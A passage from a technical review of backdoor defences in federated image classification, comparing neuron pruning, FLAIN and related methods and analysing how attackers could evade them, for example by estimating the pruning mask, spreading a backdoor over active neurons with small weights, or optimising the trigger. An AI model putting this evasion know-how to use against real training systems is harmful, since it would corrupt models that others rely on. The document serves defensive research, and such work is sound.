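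The result suggests that the method doesn't depend on full participation, at least on MNIST. But with fewer clients per round, attackers also take part less often. If the selection is truly random, 58% of rounds with five clients include no attacker, compared with 2.5% of rounds with 25. The paper's threat model assumes at least one attacker in every round, but the paper doesn't report whether that held in this test.

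### What the distributed attack on CIFAR-10 shows

For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues chose the distributed attack because it was the strongest known at the time. Lian and colleagues found that most of its strength comes from the number of attackers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, four of the ten clients were attackers, so they supplied 40% of the updates in every training round and during fine-tuning. In Lian and colleagues' main experiment, four of 100 clients were attackers, and they supplied on average 0.4 of the ten updates in each round, or 4%.

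The CIFAR-10 test was severe in its number of attackers but probably mild in its trigger layout. Wu and colleagues say they used the same strategies as the original distributed attack, which places the pieces of the trigger close together. Lian and colleagues found that dividing the trigger helps the attacker least in this layout. When they moved the pieces to the four corners of the image, the divided trigger still worked 58.4% of the time after repair with Neural Cleanse, compared with 35.4% when the same four attackers all used the complete trigger. With the compact layout, the divided trigger worked 11.7% of the time and the complete trigger 20.9%.

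Wu and colleagues also measured only the complete trigger, so we can't tell from their 13.0% whether single pieces still worked. The repair tests of Lian and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, since no single piece still worked in any of their models once the complete trigger had stopped working.

The CIFAR-10 experiment differed from the digit experiments in dataset, network, trigger and number of attackers, so it's unclear why the method did worse on CIFAR-10. A run with one attacker and another with four attackers who all use the complete trigger would help separate the causes. Repeating the runs would also help, because Lian and colleagues found that the same attack sometimes succeeded with one random seed and failed with another.

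They also tried ordinary Fine-Pruning on their federated CIFAR-10 models, which gives an outside check on pruning in this setting. The server used 100 clean images to rank the channels, pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by more than one point, restored the last channel and fine-tuned for five epochs. With the compact layout on a ResNet-18, the divided trigger's success rate fell from 86.4% to 85.9%, while clean accuracy fell by about five points. Wu and colleagues got a much better result from pruning with client reports, which cut average attack success roughly in half. The two tests do not directly contradict each other, because they differ in the networks, the share of attackers and the source of the rankings.

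Lian and colleagues mistakenly list the preprint by Wu and colleagues among the pruning defences for which they found no test against a divided trigger. The preprint includes such a test on CIFAR-10. The repairs Lian and colleagues tried did not include zeroing extreme weights, which had removed the backdoors that pruning missed on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether that step would work against trigger pieces placed in the corners.

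## What pruning costs in clean accuracy when clients hold different data

Without fine-tuning, pruning and zeroing lowered the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' models by about one to six points on average, depending on the dataset. In all of these experiments, each client held only three of the ten classes. This skew had done little harm before pruning. When Wu and colleagues trained on digits with three, five or seven labels per client, the three-label model took more rounds to learn the digits and fewer to learn the backdoor, but all three models ended above 98% on both tasks. In their conference paper, they call the three-label case much harder to defend than the others and test the defence only on that case.

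Pruning can reduce clean accuracy more when client data is skewed, because the server averages the clients' reports. A channel that matters a great deal to a few clients can look unimportant on average.

### A channel that only three clients need

Take ten clients with three digits each and a layer of 50 channels. On average, three clients hold any given digit. Suppose that one channel responds strongly to zeros and barely to anything else. The three clients with zeros rank it 45th, close to the most active, and the other seven rank it 5th. Its mean rank is

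$$\frac{3\times 45 + 7\times 5}{10} = 17$$

Each client uses every rank once, so the mean ranks of any $k$ channels must average at least $(k+1)/2$. At most 33 channels can therefore have a mean rank of 17 or less, so the channel for zeros is 33rd or earlier in the pruning order. In Wu and colleagues' digit experiments, ranking-based pruning removed at least 33 channels in 15 of the 18 cases. The channel is kept only if removing it lowers average accuracy enough for the accuracy check to stop the pruning.

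If $h$ of the ten clients hold zeros, the same assumptions give a mean rank of $5+4h$. The table shows this rank for different degrees of skew. The mean rank over all 50 channels is always 25.5.

| Classes per client | Clients that hold zeros, on average | Mean rank of the channel for zeros | Keep votes out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 33 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 10 |

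Chance can make the skew worse for some digits. If every client draws its three digits independently, there is a 12% chance that exactly one client holds a given digit. The channel for that digit then has a mean rank of 9.

Voting has the same problem. Suppose the server announces a pruning rate of 70%, so each client votes to keep its 15 most active channels. The channel for zeros gets three keep votes. Suppose also that every client votes to keep the same ten channels, which detect strokes common to all digits. Each client then has five votes left for channels that serve its own digits. With three clients per digit, these 50 votes cover about 17 channels with three votes each. The server first prunes the 23 channels that got no votes. If it continues until it has pruned 35, as the announced rate implies, it must also remove 12 of the 17 digit-specific channels, and which digits lose theirs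 depends on the tie-breaking rule.

### What ranks and votes discard

The distortion comes from replacing activations with ranks or votes, and averaging the raw activations would avoid it. Suppose the channel for zeros averages 10 on zeros and 0 on other digits. Zeros make up a third of the images of the three clients that hold them, so those clients record an average of 3.3 and the other seven record 0. The mean over all ten clients is 1.0, exactly what the channel would average on the pooled data. Suppose a second channel outputs 0.5 on every image and every client ranks it 20th. With raw averages, the server would prune this uninformative channel first because 0.5 is less than 1.0, but with rankings it prunes the channel for zeros first because that channel's average rank is 17.

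Voting orders this pair correctly at some pruning rates and incorrectly at others. At a rate of 70%, the uninformative channel gets no keep votes, so it is pruned first. At 30%, each client votes to prune only its 15 least active channels, so the uninformative channel gets ten keep votes. The channel for zeros still gets three, so it is pruned before the uninformative one.

Ranks and votes limit how much one attacker can change the total, but they lower clean accuracy, and the loss grows as the clients' data become less alike.

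The distortion matters most when the backdoor is only partly dormant. If every client ranks the backdoor channel 3rd, the server removes it long before the channel for zeros. If the backdoor channel is slightly active on all images, like the uninformative channel above, it ranks after the channel for zeros. The server must then either leave the backdoor intact or lose some accuracy on zeros to remove it.

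The example is deliberately extreme. Channels that detect closed loops respond to 0, 6, 8 and 9, so they may still be active on clients without zeros. If those seven clients ranked the channel 20th instead of 5th, its mean rank would be 27.5, which is above average. The accuracy lost to the distortion therefore depends on how specialised the channels are, which Wu and colleagues do not measure.

The server could protect specialised channels with a different merging rule, such as keeping any channel that at least three clients rank near the top. This would save the channel for zeros, but three colluding attackers could use the same rule to save the backdoor channel. The server cannot tell these attackers from three honest clients with unusual data using the reports alone.

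### Losing a class without a large drop in average accuracy

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when accuracy on one class falls a lot. With ten equally common classes, a class that drops from 98% to 73% lowers the average by 2.5 points. Pruning alone lowered accuracy on digits by about as much, an average of 2.6 points with rankings and 2.5 with votes. Wu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the model could have become slightly worse on every digit or stopped recognising a quarter of one digit's images.

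The one-point stopping rule also allows uneven damage, since a single class can lose ten points of accuracy in one step without stopping the pruning. The rule is even weaker with more classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200, and losing one of them completely lowers average accuracy by at most half a point, which would never trigger the rule.

The accuracy loss would also differ between clients. If the model stops recognising zeros, a client whose data are one-third zeros loses about a third of its correct answers, while the seven clients without zeros lose no accuracy on their own data.

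Research on pruning for compression suggests that this kind of damage is common. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that compression disproportionately harmed a small subset of classes while overall accuracy stayed similar. Pruning significantly affected one of CIFAR-10's ten classes when it removed 30% or 50% of the weights, and two when it removed 90%. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) controlled for model type, dataset and pruning technique, and found that accuracy fell more on underrepresented and complex classes than on others.

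*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces such gaps to two properties of the loss on each group's data. A standard approximation shows why they matter. If pruning changes the weights by $\delta$, the loss on group $a$ changes by about

$$g_a^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_a\,\delta$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of that group's loss and $H_a$ is its Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. The same pruning therefore does more harm to a group whose loss is steep or sharply curved. A class that few clients hold has little influence on the averaged model, so training may leave its gradient relatively large. That would add to the harm from distorted rankings, but it is an inference, because these three studies did not test federated pruning with client reports. The 2022 paper also developed a retraining technique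 that largely removed the disparities. Federated fine-tuning might do something similar, but Wu and colleagues' recovery figures are overall averages too.

When clients hold very different data, pruning can do damage that even a per-class accuracy test misses. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by plain federated averaging under extreme skew, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05. After 100 rounds, the model's accuracy was 43.05% overall and 0% on several classes. For every class, including those, the study still found a set of channels that was sufficient to recognise it. The model had learned the classes but was not using those channels properly. If a server pruned them, accuracy on the failed classes would stay at 0%, so the test would show no loss, even though further training might have made the channels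 usable.

A server could stop pruning when accuracy on the worst class falls too far, instead of using average accuracy. This needs more labelled images, because with 20 images per class, a single mistake changes a class's accuracy by five percentage points.

### Three sources of lost accuracy

The defence can reduce clean accuracy, and skewed client data explain only part of the loss. The loss can come from distorted neuron rankings, from removing neurons that several tasks share, or from zeroing weights that the model needed.

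Distorted rankings place specialised neurons too early in the pruning order. The resulting loss of clean accuracy should mainly affect classes that few clients hold, and it should disappear if the server can rank neurons on balanced data.

Removing shared neurons can lower accuracy under any data distribution, however well the server ranks them. Removing stroke detectors used to recognize many digits, for example, would lower accuracy across many classes.

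The last step zeroes weights based only on their size, without using client rankings. A network without a backdoor can also have useful large weights, and this rule can't distinguish them from the attacker's.

One experiment could separate the accuracy lost to distorted client reports, to removing useful neurons, and to zeroing extreme weights. Researchers would train a model with no attacker and prune two copies to the same depth, one in the order given by client reports and the other in the order given by balanced data. The difference in accuracy between the copies would measure the distortion, and any accuracy lost in the second copy would come from removing useful neurons. Measuring accuracy before and after the server zeroes extreme weights would isolate the effect of that step. Researchers would need to record accuracy by class throughout.

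### The cost when nobody attacks

A server that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor must either run the defence on every model or risk missing an attack. The accuracy lost by defending a clean model therefore matters as much as the accuracy lost by defending an infected one. Wu and colleagues included an attacker in all their experiments, but Fang and Chen measured clean accuracy with no attack. They compared FedMV, their version of the pruning method, with plain averaging and five other defences.

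| Method | How it works | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No defence | 71.70 | 37.80 |
| FedDF | Trains the global model to imitate the clients' combined predictions | 70.03 | 37.03 |
| FedRAD | As FedDF, with more weight for clients whose predictions are often the median | 68.55 | 35.89 |
| FedMV | Prunes by client rankings and zeroes outlying weights | 63.28 | 32.06 |
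| Robust LR | Reverses updates on which too few clients agree | 65.57 | 33.15 |
| DeepSight | Groups similar clients and excludes suspicious groups | 64.32 | 31.08 |
| Bulyan | Discards updates far from the others | 61.01 | 28.90 |

FedMV lost 8.4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, more than the other two methods that repair the global model but less than Bulyan. Relative to the accuracy of plain averaging, these losses were about 12% and 15%.

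Fang and Chen used 20 clients in their attack tests, four of them malicious, and divided the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0. They don't repeat the setup for the test without attacks, but it was presumably the same apart from the attackers. If the parameter is 1.0 for each class, two random images from one CIFAR-10 client share a class about 18% of the time, compared with 33% when each client holds three classes in equal amounts. The skew was then milder than in Wu and colleagues' experiments, yet the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 was much larger.

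Differences in how the two papers applied the method probably explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues prune once, after training, and check accuracy as they go. In Fang and Chen's version, clients send rankings with their models in every round, and the server zeroes outlying weights every few rounds. Fang and Chen describe neither an accuracy check nor a pruning rate. Honest clients can repair some of the damage between prunings, but the next pruning may cause it again. They also used a different network for CIFAR-10, with only two convolutional layers, which may have had fewer redundant channels.

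In runs with attackers, Fang and Chen saw clean accuracy drop suddenly in some rounds, which they attribute to the server zeroing large weights that the main task needed. This is the clearest evidence that the zeroing step can seriously reduce clean accuracy, although they did not run the method without that step. The drops also make the table harder to interpret, because if accuracy drops after each zeroing and then recovers, a single figure depends on how recently the server last zeroed weights.

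A more basic problem is that Fang and Chen may have pruned filters in the wrong order. In their description, the least active filter gets the smallest rank, and the server prunes the filters with the *larger* average ranks. Taken literally, this removes the most active filters. The preprint's wording could lead to the same mistake, since clients rank neurons in ascending order of activation and the server then prunes in "decreasing order of the global dormant ranking". If Fang and Chen's code matches their text, the 8.4 points measure the accuracy lost by pruning in the wrong order. The code may well be correct and the wording wrong, but until someone checks, the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy the method loses when used as Wu and colleagues intended.

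### FLAIN: reversing updates instead of deleting neurons

If non-IID reports were the main problem, a server with balanced clean images should be able to prune well. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025) came close to testing this in *FLAIN*, which proposes an alternative to pruning. They assume the server holds a small clean set with equally many images per class, so it doesn't need client reports.

FLAIN works on the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. Each input to that layer has a column of outgoing weights, one for each neuron in the layer. Ding and colleagues call the inputs themselves neurons, though they are usually smaller units than the channels in Wu and colleagues' method. For example, a channel with a 4×4 output grid normally supplies 16 separate inputs.

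1. Before training, the server saves the layer's initial weights $W_0$.
2. After training, it computes the total change $\Delta W = W - W_0$. It also runs the clean images through the model and records accuracy and the average value $\bar{x}_i$ of every input.
3. It sets a threshold $\lambda$ just above the lowest average and reverses the training change for every input at or below it.
4. It measures accuracy on the clean images again. If the drop is smaller than a tolerance $\rho$, it raises $\lambda$ slightly and repeats the reversal with more inputs.
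5. Once the drop reaches $\rho$, it rescales the layer's weights to restore their original overall size and returns the model.

The rule for the weights leaving input $i$ is

$$w_i^{*} = \begin{cases} w_{i,0} - \Delta w_i & \text{if } \bar{x}_i \le \lambda \\ w_{i,0} + \Delta w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line simply leaves the trained weights as they are. Pruning would set the weights in the first line to zero.

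Suppose a weight to the attacker's label started at 0.02 and ended at 0.50. Training raised it by 0.48, so the reversal sets it to 0.02 − 0.48 = −0.46. On clean images the input is near zero, so the weight has little effect. On a triggered image, where the input is 10, the trained weight adds 5 points to the attacker's label. Pruning would change that contribution to 0, and the reversal would change it to −4.6.

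Reversing neurons instead of pruning them can make a large difference when a backdoor is spread over many neurons. In the earlier example, ten neurons each add 1 point and the attacker's label leads by 5, so pruning has to remove six of them to defeat the backdoor. If the initial weights are close to zero, reversing a neuron changes its contribution from about +1 to about −1, so reversing three is enough.

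Reversing the wrong input can also reduce accuracy more than pruning it. If a low-activation input responds to a rare class, pruning removes evidence for that class, while reversal turns it into evidence against the class. The accuracy check has to catch this, which is one reason FLAIN needs a balanced clean set.

Ding and colleagues used ten clients, four of them malicious, and poisoned 30% of the data. The server had 60 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other datasets. They compared FLAIN with pruning on the same layer. They don't state which images the pruning baseline used to rank the inputs, but the server's balanced set is the only clean data in their setup. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that relabel airplane images. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

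| Data and attack | Attacker's label | No defence | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, whole trigger | Dog | 97.3, 85.6 | 84.1, 85.0 | 0.1, 85.1 |
| IID, whole trigger | Frog | 97.4, 84.3 | 14.5, 82.9 | 0.0, 83.2 |
| IID, whole trigger | Horse | 97.1, 85.4 | 65.3, 81.2 | 0.3, 82.8 |
| Non-IID, divided trigger | Dog | 91.9, 77.7 | 79.2, 73.2 | 1.9, 75.1 |
| Non-IID, divided trigger | Frog | 94.3, 79.4 | 88.6, 72.4 | 1.8, 74.6 |
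| Non-IID, divided trigger | Horse | 97.4, 80.1 | 92.2, 75.2 | 1.7, 78.4 |

With non-IID data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), pruning left attack success between 79% and 92% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points on average. FLAIN left attack success below 2% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. With IID data, FLAIN lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on average, not the 0.6% that Ding and colleagues state in their text.

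In Ding and colleagues' tests, pruning's average accuracy loss rose from 2.1 points on IID data to 5.5 on non-IID data, but the attack also changed, so either the data or the attack could be responsible. The IID tests used a centralised attack, in which every malicious client trains on the whole trigger, while the non-IID tests used a distributed attack. Comparing defences within each half of the table is fairer because they faced the same attack on the same kind of data.

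Pruning removed backdoors much more effectively on easier datasets. In the non-IID tests, attack success after pruning was at most 0.2% on MNIST and at most 3% on EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits, but it was 56% to 77% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Why balanced data did not rescue pruning

If the baseline did use the server's balanced images, distorted client rankings can't have caused its failure on CIFAR-10. The baseline also had no step that zeroed extreme weights, so the accuracy it lost must have come from deleting inputs that the model needed. A server that switched from client rankings to its own clean data could still end up with a damaged model and a working backdoor.

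FLAIN complicates the explanation because it also chooses inputs by their low average activation on clean images, yet it defeated the attacks that pruning missed. This suggests that low-activation inputs carried part of the backdoor, but active inputs carried enough of it for the backdoor to survive pruning. Reversing the part in the low-activation inputs could then have cancelled the rest. Alternatively, FLAIN may simply have changed more inputs than pruning did before accuracy fell to the limit. Ding and colleagues don't report how many inputs either method changed, so either explanation could be right.

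FLAIN's baseline tests only the pruning step of the federated method. Wu and colleagues remove entire channels and then zero extreme weights. The second step lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 well below the level that pruning alone had reached.

Another experiment with 20 clients varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 50%. On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered attack success when 10% of clients were malicious, but it also substantially reduced clean accuracy. Its protection declined sharply as that share rose. On MNIST, pruning stayed effective across the whole range.

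Some of the loss in these experiments comes from the limit the server chooses, because a server that prunes until accuracy falls by a set amount will lose about that amount. A small loss is therefore a good result only if the backdoor is gone too. The actual loss can also exceed the limit. Ding and colleagues set the limit, $\rho$, to at most 3.5 points, but FLAIN lost 4.8 points in the non-IID frog test. The server measures the drop on 600 clean images, where 3.5 points is only 21 images, so the measured drop can differ from the real one. FLAIN's pseudocode, like Wu and colleagues' pruning loop, also returns the first model that reaches the limit, which may already be past it.

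FLAIN's need for balanced clean data may be hard to meet in practice, since federated learning exists largely because the server can't collect such data. Ding and colleagues found that 20 images per class were enough and that more helped little. They tested only balanced sets, so their results don't show what happens when the server has few or no images of some classes.

Pruning still seems to reduce accuracy less than some defences that screen updates during training. In the same non-IID tests, Krum, which selects the client model closest to the others, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78–80% to 33–37%. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised federated learning, which has no central server, also found that defences that rely on clients sending similar updates lost much of their protection on non-IID data.

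### Missing measurements

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures federated neuron pruning across a range of non-IID settings or reports its accuracy for each class. Ding and colleagues compare IID data with one Dirichlet setting, but their baseline ranks neurons without client reports, and they use a different attack in each setting.

Other defences have had such tests. *Defending the Edge* (2025) evaluated a defence based on the clients' internal representations at five Dirichlet values from 0.1 to 1.0, against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 79.80% at 0.1 to 91.81% with IID data, and the paper reports that every result was within 0.30% of the accuracy without a defence. The comparison is needed at each setting because accuracy falls with skew even without a defence. A separate test in the same paper gives a gap of 4.21 points at a Dirichlet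 value of 0.2, so even this defence's effect on clean accuracy is uncertain.

The closest test comes from work on compression, where pruning removes weights to save computation instead of using client activation reports to find a backdoor. *CA-AFP* (2026) compared federated pruning methods when each client held three, two or one classes. With one class per client, two existing methods fell to about 50% accuracy, which the paper attributes largely to conflicting gradients from clients with different data. Both relied on one global model, while the methods that did better grouped similar clients together. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the accuracy lost to pruning from the accuracy lost by making very different clients share a model. It also had no fine-tuning after pruning.

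## Can an attacker keep the backdoor on active neurons?

Pruning alone missed most of the digit backdoors that Wu and colleagues planted, even though those attackers did not try to avoid it. In a pruning-aware attack, the attacker deliberately ties the backdoor to neurons that the defender will keep, so clean accuracy collapses before pruning reaches the backdoor.

### The 2018 attack

Liu and colleagues described this attack in the 2018 paper that introduced Fine-Pruning. The attacker is an outside firm that trains the whole network for a customer. The firm can measure which neurons stay dormant on clean images, just as the customer will, and train the backdoor into the others. Pruning alone failed against this attack because the backdoor neurons were not dormant, so Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning. Clean images activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training on clean images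 changes those neurons' weights and can overwrite the backdoor.

In federated learning, a malicious client supplies one update among many and sees only its own data, so it has less control over where the backdoor ends up. But fine-tuning is also a weaker defense, because the malicious clients take part in it.

### The defenders' argument

Wu and colleagues argue that a pruning-aware attacker gains little against their method. Their case runs as follows.

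1. To put the backdoor on neurons that will survive, the attacker needs the final pruning mask, the record of which neurons the server keeps. The mask depends on reports from all the clients, and they consider it nearly impossible to obtain in practice.
2. Malicious clients are a minority, so their own reports hardly change the mask.
3. If the backdoor uses dormant neurons, pruning removes it.
4. If the backdoor avoids dormant neurons, it has to outweigh the larger number of neurons that support the correct label. That takes extreme weights, which the server sets to zero.
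5. If the attacker keeps its weights small to avoid this, the backdoor needs more neurons to have the same effect. It has to draw on dormant ones, which pruning removes.

The attacker therefore faces a dilemma: a backdoor without dormant neurons needs extreme weights, and a backdoor without extreme weights needs dormant neurons.

They say they tested two other attackers besides those that sent false rankings. One used the pruning mask to train the backdoor into essential neurons, and the other limited its own extreme weights during training. They report that the first had almost no influence on the results when 10% of the clients were malicious, and that pruning significantly reduced the threat from the second.

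These are the only results the paper gives. As with the false rankings, it has no table or figure for either test, so readers can't tell whether "significantly" means a fall to 5% or to 50%. It also doesn't explain how the first attacker got a mask that is supposed to be nearly impossible to get.

A more serious gap is that the paper describes the two attackers separately. An attacker that uses only essential neurons may still rely on extreme weights, and one that only limits its weights may still rely on dormant neurons. If the dilemma holds, both should fail. Testing for a way around it requires a single attacker that uses only essential neurons and also limits its weights, and the paper reports no such test.

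### What malicious clients learn about the mask

The claim that the attacker can't know the mask holds during the original training, because the mask doesn't exist yet. But in the published algorithm, the server then sends the pruned model to every client for fine-tuning, and a malicious client can compare it with the unpruned model to see which neurons were removed.

| Stage | What a malicious client receives | Defence steps still to come |
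|---|---|---|
| Joint training | The global model in each round | Pruning, then zeroing extreme weights |
| Pruning | The trained model, plus the whole pruning order if the server has no adequate validation set | Zeroing extreme weights |
| Fine-tuning | The pruned model | Zeroing extreme weights |
| Zeroing extreme weights | Nothing | None |

The order of these steps weakens the attacker's dilemma. The server never prunes again once fine-tuning begins, so the attacker no longer needs to keep its neurons from looking dormant. It has about ten rounds to train the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and only needs to avoid extreme weights. The defense then depends on the claim that too few neurons remain for this to work.

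The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this claim is weak. The attackers used fine-tuning to restore backdoors that pruning had removed, and zeroing did not remove them again. Wu and colleagues don't describe those attackers as adapting to the defence. An attacker that deliberately kept its weights small would probably have done at least as well.

The server could close part of this gap by skipping fine-tuning, which is optional, or by collecting new reports and pruning again afterwards. Skipping fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 but more on the other two datasets. The server should also keep the removed neurons at zero during fine-tuning, because a client could otherwise send updates that bring them back. Wu and colleagues don't say whether their server did this.

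The closest published measurement of an attacker that knows the mask is the 44.7% success rate that Huang and colleagues recorded against Lockdown. Lockdown has no step that zeroes extreme weights, so the figure is better evidence about the effect of knowing the mask than about Wu and colleagues' whole defence.

### Estimating the mask from one client's data

An approximate mask may be enough for an attacker. Every client receives the global model in each round and can rank the model's neurons using its own data. If all clients hold similar data, a malicious client's ranking will be close to the merged ranking, so the client can predict most of the mask without seeing any other report.

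Skewed data make the attacker's prediction worse, mainly for specialised neurons. In the earlier example of a channel that responds only to zeros, a malicious client with zeros in its data would think the channel was safe from pruning, although the server is likely to prune it. The prediction is much better for a channel that detects a stroke found in most digits, because every client ranks it highly. The channels that are easiest to identify as safe are therefore the ones the model needs most.

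Mistakes also matter less if the backdoor uses several neurons, so even a rough estimate of the mask helps the attacker a great deal. Suppose the backdoor uses ten neurons and works as long as six of them survive. If each neuron the attacker picks has an independent 70% chance of surviving, the backdoor survives pruning with a probability of about 85%. If the attacker instead picks ten of 50 neurons at random and the server keeps 15 of the 50, the probability is about 3%.

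Controlling only a minority of clients limits what an attacker can do with false reports, but it doesn't prevent this attack. The bounds on how much a few lying clients can change the pruning order assume that honest clients rank the backdoor's neurons low. If the backdoor sits on neurons that ordinary images activate, honest clients rank those neurons high themselves, and the attacker can report truthfully.

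An attacker who controls only a small share of the clients has limited influence on the model during training. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed their scaling attack to overcome that limit, and Wu and colleagues use it in their experiments. Wu and colleagues' server doesn't restrict the size of updates, though doing so would make it harder for a minority of clients to choose which neurons carry the backdoor.

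### Many active neurons with ordinary weights

The dilemma assumes that a backdoor without dormant neurons has too few neurons to work with. It does not cover a backdoor that uses many active neurons, with an ordinary weight on each.

Take the simplified layer from the discussion of extreme weights, in which each channel multiplies its input by one weight and adds the result to a label's score. The server zeroes weights above 1.5. Inputs can now take any positive value. Suppose the correct label normally leads the attacker's label by $M$ points, and the trigger raises the input of each of $k$ backdoor channels by $d$. If each of those channels has a weight $w$ towards the attacker's label, the trigger adds $kwd$ points to that label. It overturns the prediction if

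$$w > \frac{M}{k\,d}$$

The table gives this minimum weight for a lead of five points.

| Backdoor channels | Minimum weight if the trigger raises each input by 1 | Minimum weight if it raises each input by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The server zeroes the weight in both cases when there is one channel, but never when there are five or more. The formula doesn't include the channels' activation on clean images, so they can be as active as any others in the layer, in which case pruning wouldn't target them.

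Active channels have a drawback for the attacker, because they feed the attacker's label on clean images too. Ten channels with an average input of 2 and a weight of 0.5 add ten points to that label on every image. The network can subtract a constant amount, but it can't subtract the variation from image to image. Suppose that each input varies independently with a standard deviation $s$, and that the weights are just large enough for the average triggered image. The attacker's label then trails the correct one by

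$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,d}{s}$$

standard deviations on clean images. With $d = s$ and one channel, that is a single standard deviation, and if the variation follows a bell curve, about 16% of clean images get the wrong label. Ten channels make it 3.2 standard deviations, and the figure falls to about 0.08%. Spreading the backdoor therefore hides it from the accuracy test as well as from the limit on weights. Real channels respond to related features, so their variation would cancel less than this.

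The example shows only that an attacker could escape the dilemma in principle. Three things could prevent this in a real network. A trigger of a few pixels may not be able to raise the activations of many active channels at once. Honest clients also keep changing the weights of active channels as they train, which may weaken the backdoor once the attackers stop taking part. Finally, pruning leaves fewer channels to use. In the digit network, about 15 of 50 channels remain, so a backdoor on ten of them would occupy two thirds of the layer while the model still has to recognise digits. This limit matters less in a wider layer. If 70% of 512 channels are pruned, about 154 remain, and ten channels are only 6% of them.

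The dilemma should therefore hold better in small networks than in large ones. The tests of zeroing without pruning are consistent with this, since attack success stayed much higher on the large network. But no published test measures a backdoor that an attacker deliberately spreads over active neurons under federated pruning. *DF-LoGiT* showed only that active neurons can carry a backdoor outside a federated setting.

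A good test would use the combined attacker missing from Wu and colleagues' experiments, at several network widths and degrees of skew. Researchers would record attack success after pruning, after fine-tuning and after zeroing, and how active the backdoor's neurons are on clean images. Without the activity measurement, a successful attack wouldn't show which half of the argument had failed.

### Three attacks in 2023

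Fang and Chen ran the first outside test of the defence in 2023, using three attacks against FedMV, their version of it. Two of the attacks already existed and were not designed to avoid pruning. These were the distributed backdoor attack of Xie and colleagues and Neurotoxin, which places the backdoor in weights that other clients' training rarely changes. The third was Fang and Chen's own attack, F3BA, designed to get past federated defences in general.

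F3BA assumes that the attacker controls how its own clients train and can choose the trigger. It reverses the signs of a small share of the weights that matter least to the main task, typically 1%, and adjusts the trigger so that the network reacts to it more strongly. It doesn't scale up its updates. Reversing a sign leaves the size of a weight unchanged, so a weight inside the server's limits generally stays inside them. Adjusting the trigger raises $d$ in the formula above, which lowers the weight that the backdoor needs. A trigger can produce a strong response while staying within the normal range of pixel values, so extreme weights are not the attacker's only option after the inputs are normalised, contrary to what Wu and colleagues thought.

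Fang and Chen chose the participants at random in each round. All three attacks got through FedMV on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the distributed attack and Neurotoxin soon faded, while F3BA kept working. Fang and Chen plot the FedMV results as curves and don't give the numbers.

The success of the two older attacks is surprising, because Wu and colleagues had cut the distributed attack's success rate to 13.0% on the same dataset. Attackers adapting to pruning can't explain it. A more likely reason is that FedMV prunes during training, so malicious clients can relearn the backdoor in the next round and see in each new global model what the server removed. Fang and Chen may also have pruned the filters in the wrong order, in which case the test is weak evidence about whether the backdoor neurons were dormant.

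The results on Tiny-ImageNet may not be due to the defence either. In an appendix, Fang and Chen report that when they drew clients at random, the distributed attack failed on that dataset even under plain averaging. F3BA's success is more informative, but Fang and Chen chose which weights to alter by how important each was to the main task. They did not measure how active the affected neurons were, so the backdoor might have been on dormant neurons that FedMV failed to remove.

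They measured what each part of F3BA contributes, but only against CRFL, a defence that clips the model's weights and adds noise to them. After 50 rounds on Tiny-ImageNet, attack success was 50.8% with ordinary backdoor training, 71.4% when they also reversed signs, and 98.8% when they adjusted the trigger too. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.0%, 88.9% and 99.0%. Adjusting the trigger made the largest difference on both datasets. Wu and colleagues tested only fixed triggers, so their results probably overstate how well the defence would hold against an attacker that can choose its own.

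### Rarely updated neurons are not always rarely active

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proposes the opposite approach, which places the backdoor in "redundant" neurons, whose weights change little while the global model trains. The attacker is a single client that knows nothing about the other clients' data or how the server combines updates. It observes the global model over several rounds, looks for neurons that change little but respond to the trigger, and trains the backdoor only into those. The main goal is to make the backdoor last, since honest clients are unlikely to overwrite weights that they barely change.

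It is easy to confuse rarely updated neurons with dormant ones. For a ReLU neuron, the gradient of the loss with respect to an incoming weight $w_j$ on a single image is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \begin{cases} e\,x_j & \text{if the neuron is active} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where $x_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies and $e$ measures how much the loss would change if the neuron's output rose slightly. Dormant neurons are therefore rarely updated.

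A neuron can be active on every image and still receive tiny updates because $e$ is close to zero. This happens when later layers hardly use the neuron, or when the model already classifies nearly all the images correctly and confidently. Updates can also cancel. If half of the clients raise a weight by 0.1 and the other half lower it by 0.1, the weight doesn't change in the global model. Cancellation is more likely when clients hold different data, and an attacker who sees only the global model can't distinguish cancellation from redundancy.

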